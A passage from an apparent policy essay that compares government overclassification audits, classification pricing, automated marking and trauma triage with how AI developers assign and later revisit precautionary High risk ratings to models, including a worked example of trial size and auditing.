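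Congress did order a weaker kind of audit in the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, which required inspectors general to evaluate how their agencies classified information, but not to judge individual officials. The *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019), from the inspectors' joint council (CIGIE), covers reviews at 13 agencies in 2013 and follow-ups in 2016. The table gives the clearest figures.

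| Agency | Review | Documents checked | Overclassified | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 2013 | 220 | 23, including other misclassification | 70% had some discrepancy |
| State | 2013 | 34 | 1 | – |
| Agency for International Development | 2013 | 21 | 0 | only 5 correctly marked |
| Energy | 2016 | 232 | at most 17 | 153 had marking errors |
| Transportation (two offices) | 2016 | – | about 7.5% and 3.5% | – |

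The Justice Department's inspector general likewise found no sign of widespread misclassification in a sample from fiscal 2012, although the department administered its rules poorly (DOJ OIG, 2013).

These rates are far below the 50% to 90% that experienced officials have estimated, partly because the inspectors mostly checked whether officials had followed procedure. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* criticizes the Defense Department's inspector for examining how officials classified information rather than what they classified and why. The Federation's *IG Finds Classification Program at EPA Full of Errors* describes an inspector objecting to a marking with one slash instead of two.

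Both sets of figures could be right. An inspector who checks a memo against an outdated classification guide will find no error, while an official who considers whether the memo needs to be secret will conclude that it doesn't. An auditor of an AI company could make the same mistake as the inspector by checking only whether the company followed its safety framework. If the framework requires a High rating for every doubtful model, the company would pass the audit even if its High tier were full of false alarms.

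Revising the guides themselves has produced more visible results. In 1995, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary began a review of her department's guides that led the department to declassify the complete list of US nuclear tests. In the government-wide review that ended in 2012, agencies examined 3,103 guides and canceled or merged 869, according to *A Proposal to Reduce Government Overclassification of Information Related to National Security* (Lin, 2014). Merging two guides doesn't necessarily make anything public, so the 2012 result is weaker evidence of success than O'Leary's.

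The audits may have improved administration. Eleven inspectors said in 2013 that their agencies did not fully follow the rules, compared with seven in 2016. The number who found overclassification fell from five to three, but nine of the 13 did not address the question in 2016, so the drop isn't evidence of progress. No inspector reported that an agency had rewarded accurate classification or punished inappropriate decisions, although the act allowed rewards. The inspectors therefore tested little of what Goitein and Shapiro had proposed.

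### Charging for secrets

Herbert Lin, a computer scientist, thinks Goitein and Shapiro left out an important cause of overclassification, which is that it costs the classifier nothing. He would put a price on every classified word. If a Secret word costs 5 units and a Top Secret word costs 50, a document with 450 Secret words and 200 Top Secret words costs 12,250 units.

An agency could use these prices to cap the total amount of secrecy, but Lin concedes that a cap would lose most of its value if officials could raise it at will. Lin prefers to convert the units into dollars and give each office a budget for classification. An office that spent less than its budget could keep some or all of the difference for other work, while one that spent more would have to take money from its other activities or ask for extra funds. In another version, an office would earn the right to create new secrets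 by declassifying old ones, which would also reduce the number of unreviewed labels.

No agency seems to have tried either version. Schwellenbach raised the difficulty of setting the cap and the value of each decision. A low value would change little, and a high one could lead an office to leave real secrets unmarked near the end of the year. The Knight First Amendment Institute's plan avoids that danger by requiring agencies to spend an amount equal to 10% of their classification costs on declassification. That would pay for removing old labels without strongly discouraging new ones.

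A cap on High ratings would be a poor rule for AI, because if a company could rate only three models High in a year, the fourth dangerous model would go without safeguards. Charging for ratings also makes less sense than it does in government, since developers already bear much of the cost of theirs. A charge for each harmless request that a safeguard blocks would be better targeted, because companies would pay for a burden that now falls on users. But a company could avoid that charge by loosening its filters instead of improving them.

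### Automated marking

The Defense Department hopes that software can classify information more accurately than people do. In October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools, to be held within six months. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that ACME would eventually become the department's single reference for original classification decisions if the trial succeeds. The Air Force had blamed the manual process for high error rates and frequent overclassification. The department also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

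Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported on the rollout in late November. Earlier that month, the Public Interest Declassification Board, an advisory body, discussed an Air Force briefing on ACME, according to *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026*. The Board published no findings. There are no results yet on whether ACME reduces overclassification.

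Simpler marking software has a mixed record. Many agencies already use a tool that formats classification markings, and the inspectors general blamed inaccurate and outdated versions of it for some of the errors they found. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop that AI could reduce mistakes but could also misclassify information faster. He also warned that an adversary might piece together a secret from several harmless-looking documents. An AI system trained on past classification decisions could also overclassify as much as the officials who made them.

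An automated system could still help researchers measure inflation. The same version could classify random samples of documents from 1996 and 2026 without seeing the original markings. If officials had marked far more of the later documents Secret than the system did, but not more of the earlier ones, they had probably become more willing to use that marking. Like a blind re-rating of old AI test results, this comparison would show whether standards had changed, but not which standard was correct.

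### Trauma triage, a cautious rule with feedback

Ambulance crews have to rate patients quickly and with little information. They take patients who seem badly hurt to a trauma center and the rest to an ordinary hospital. Taking a severely injured patient to an ordinary hospital is called under-triage, and taking someone with minor injuries to a trauma center is called over-triage. Severely injured patients who go straight to a trauma center are 30% less likely to die within 48 hours, so the rules allow a good deal of over-triage.

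The American College of Surgeons recommends at most 5% under-triage, a benchmark that *Undertriage of Pediatric Major Trauma at a Spanish Pediatric Trauma Center* still cited in October 2026. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* gives the tolerance for over-triage as up to 35%, while *A Systematic Literature Review of Trauma Systems* gives it as up to 50%. According to the Taipei study, no inclusive trauma system in the world meets the limits on under-triage while keeping over-triage acceptable.

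Even the 5% figure is easy to misread. The surgeons divide the number of severely injured patients the system missed by everyone who did not get the highest level of response, not by all the severely injured, according to *Trauma team activation and triage of severely injured patients*. The choice of denominator can matter a lot. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) followed 281,268 injured adults in Ontario, Canada, between 2009 and 2020. Of the severely injured, 63.5% first went to an ordinary hospital, but they made up only about 10% of the patients at those hospitals. That share would have been even lower if the study had included people whom the hospitals soon sent home.

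The two ways of counting also give different rates of over-triage. 12% of patients with minor injuries went to a trauma center, but that group made up 53% of the patients there. A tier can therefore consist mostly of false alarms even if most harmless cases stay out of it.

Ontario's experience also suggests that caution doesn't always grow. In 2015 the province told crews to send some less obviously injured patients to trauma centers, such as those with milder impairment of consciousness. Under-triage immediately fell by 15.2%, then rose by 2.4% a year. At that pace, the improvement would disappear in about seven years. Over-triage fell slightly over the whole period. If anything, crews drifted toward underusing the high tier, perhaps partly because patients were getting older and their injuries were harder to recognize.

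The province could detect this drift because doctors eventually diagnose every patient, whichever hospital the ambulance takes them to. Tillmann and colleagues used the diagnoses to calculate how severe each patient's injuries were, and counted anyone who died within 24 hours as severely injured. They could then identify both kinds of mistake and measure whether a new rule had changed how often each occurred.

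AI ratings have no comparable diagnosis. Safeguards can hide whether a High rating was right, as extra security did with the terrorism alerts. A Low rating is also hard to check, because terrorist attacks are rare even when the means are available. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that an unprotected model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would contribute to an attack in one year out of 20. A year without an attack should lower the company's estimate only to about 9.5%.

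Companies get better feedback on their AI risk ratings for hacking than for biology. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Tiers* that AI will probably break into weak computer systems before well-defended ones, and that organizations already have ways of reporting such attacks. Early, smaller incidents can therefore show whether ratings are roughly right. In biology, companies have to run trials to get this feedback.

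### Proposals for AI tiers

Some proposals would add intermediate warning levels below the highest thresholds. Nobody can ethically test the whole path to a biological weapon, so a company can conclude that a model falls short of a high threshold by pointing to one step the model hasn't mastered. High thresholds can therefore lead companies to rate models too low. Intermediate levels would depend on things trials can measure, such as how long a team takes to complete a step or how often an expert has to correct the model's work.

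For example, a company might commit in advance to vetting users more strictly once a model saves experts ten days on a certain task, without having to claim that the model could complete a whole weapon. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds already work somewhat like this, but without a fixed safeguard attached. However, if every new model saves experts ten days, this intermediate level also stops distinguishing between models. The company then needs a harder task, and outsiders will have trouble comparing models from before and after the change.

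Caputo and colleagues would base tiers on expected harm where possible. A tier might cover systems with, say, a 1% to 5% chance of causing a certain amount of harm. Companies would estimate both what a model could do and what attackers could do with it, and repeat the estimate before, during and after training. They would also reassess a released model if the threat changed. Safeguards could move a system into a lower tier, so ratings need not be permanent.

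This would address the problem that a model can reach a capability threshold without adding much danger. However, Koessler and colleagues found that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for such decisions. Caputo and colleagues accept this for many risks and suggest using detailed scenarios instead. They would also add a safety buffer, so that a model just below a boundary goes into the higher tier. More accurate tests would justify a smaller buffer, which would reduce false alarms without accepting more risk. Less accurate tests would justify a larger buffer, so this rule could still inflate ratings.

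Companies would need stronger evidence to shrink the buffer in higher tiers. This is close to an agreed standard for lowering a rating, but it leaves out the details people are likely to dispute. A workable standard would need to specify how large a trial must be, how small its estimated effect must be, and how old the tested model may be. If a company chooses these numbers after seeing the results, it can justify almost any rating.

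Outside reviewers could check both the standard and the result. Companies should ask them whether a rating is too high as well as whether it is too low. Anthropic's policy doesn't specifically require this. But reviewers have skewed incentives too. Like officials, they may fear criticism for missing a danger more than for approving a needless precaution, while a reviewer who depends on the company for work may be too willing to accept a low rating.

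### The danger of rating models too low

Any rule that discourages over-rating may encourage under-rating, which could be much worse. In the worked example, raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.5 would reduce false alarms by a third, sparing about 14 safe models a High rating, but would miss 0.4 more dangerous ones. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, total harm would rise from 64 to 69.

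*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society about these thresholds in 2024. Participants generally agreed that conflicts of interest could affect ratings and that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. They also generally wanted outsiders to be able to verify the thresholds. These answers show what experts expected, not what companies have done, and they predate the precautionary ratings of 2025.

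The objection is strongest against caps, penalties for over-rating, charges for each rating, and protection for people who leave ambiguous cases unmarked, because all of these discourage a High rating when the rater is unsure. They suit officials who face almost no consequences for overclassifying better than companies that may already rate too few models High.

This objection has less force against deadlines, separate marks and written reasons, because these can leave the first decision as cautious as before. A company would still apply full safeguards when in doubt and look for better evidence afterwards. It could still under-rate a risk if it then lowered the rating on weak evidence. An audit can prevent that only if the auditor looks for missed dangers as carefully as for false alarms.

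### One model under two rules

Suppose a company's new model answers virology questions very well but makes mistakes when planning laboratory work. The company thinks there is a 6% chance that the model would be dangerous in the hands of a novice. It follows the earlier 2% rule, which counts a miss as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. It later releases three more models with the same ability in biology.

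If doubt alone is enough for a High rating, the company rates the first model High, applies the safeguards and releases it. It gives the three later models the same rating because it still can't rule out the danger. Outsiders see four High ratings in a row. There is a 94% chance that all four are false alarms, but the rule doesn't require anyone to check whether they are.

The other rule requires the same safeguards on the first day, but the company labels the rating precautionary, publishes the 6% estimate and promises a decision within nine months. It also plans a laboratory trial with novices and announces which result would justify a lower rating. An outside auditor checks the plan before the trial begins.

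The size of the trial matters a great deal. The table assumes a 5% chance that the trial wrongly finds a danger in a safe model. The smaller trial has a 36% chance of detecting a real danger, the same chance the actual 2025 trial had of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

| Chance of detecting a real danger | Trial finds | Chance the model is dangerous | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|---|
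| 90% | no significant effect | 0.7% | lower the rating |
| 90% | significant effect | 53% | keep the safeguards and repeat the trial |
| 36% | no significant effect | 4% | keep the precautionary rating |
| 36% | significant effect | 31% | keep the safeguards and run a larger trial |

If the larger trial shows an effect twice, the chance of danger rises to about 95%, and the company can confirm the rating. If it shows none the first time, which is about 90% likely, the company can lower the first model's rating and release the next three without the extra safeguards.

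For those three models, the company should expect 2.8 false alarms under the bare doubt rule. With the larger trial, it should expect only 0.14 false alarms, but also 0.018 misses, which do as much harm as 0.9 false alarms. The combined harm equals that of about 1.0 false alarms, so the trial is worthwhile if running it is less of a burden than about 1.8 false alarms.

Without the audit, the second rule could be worse than the first. A company that wanted to drop its safeguards might run the smaller trial, find nothing and lower the rating anyway. The expected harm from the three later models would then be equivalent to that of about 5.9 false alarms, twice as much as under the bare doubt rule. The auditor's most important job is therefore to reject trials too small to justify a lower rating.

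The auditor must also check that the later models are no more capable than the first. If the third makes far fewer mistakes in planning laboratory work, the trial that cleared its predecessors no longer covers it, and the company has to give it a precautionary High rating with a new deadline.
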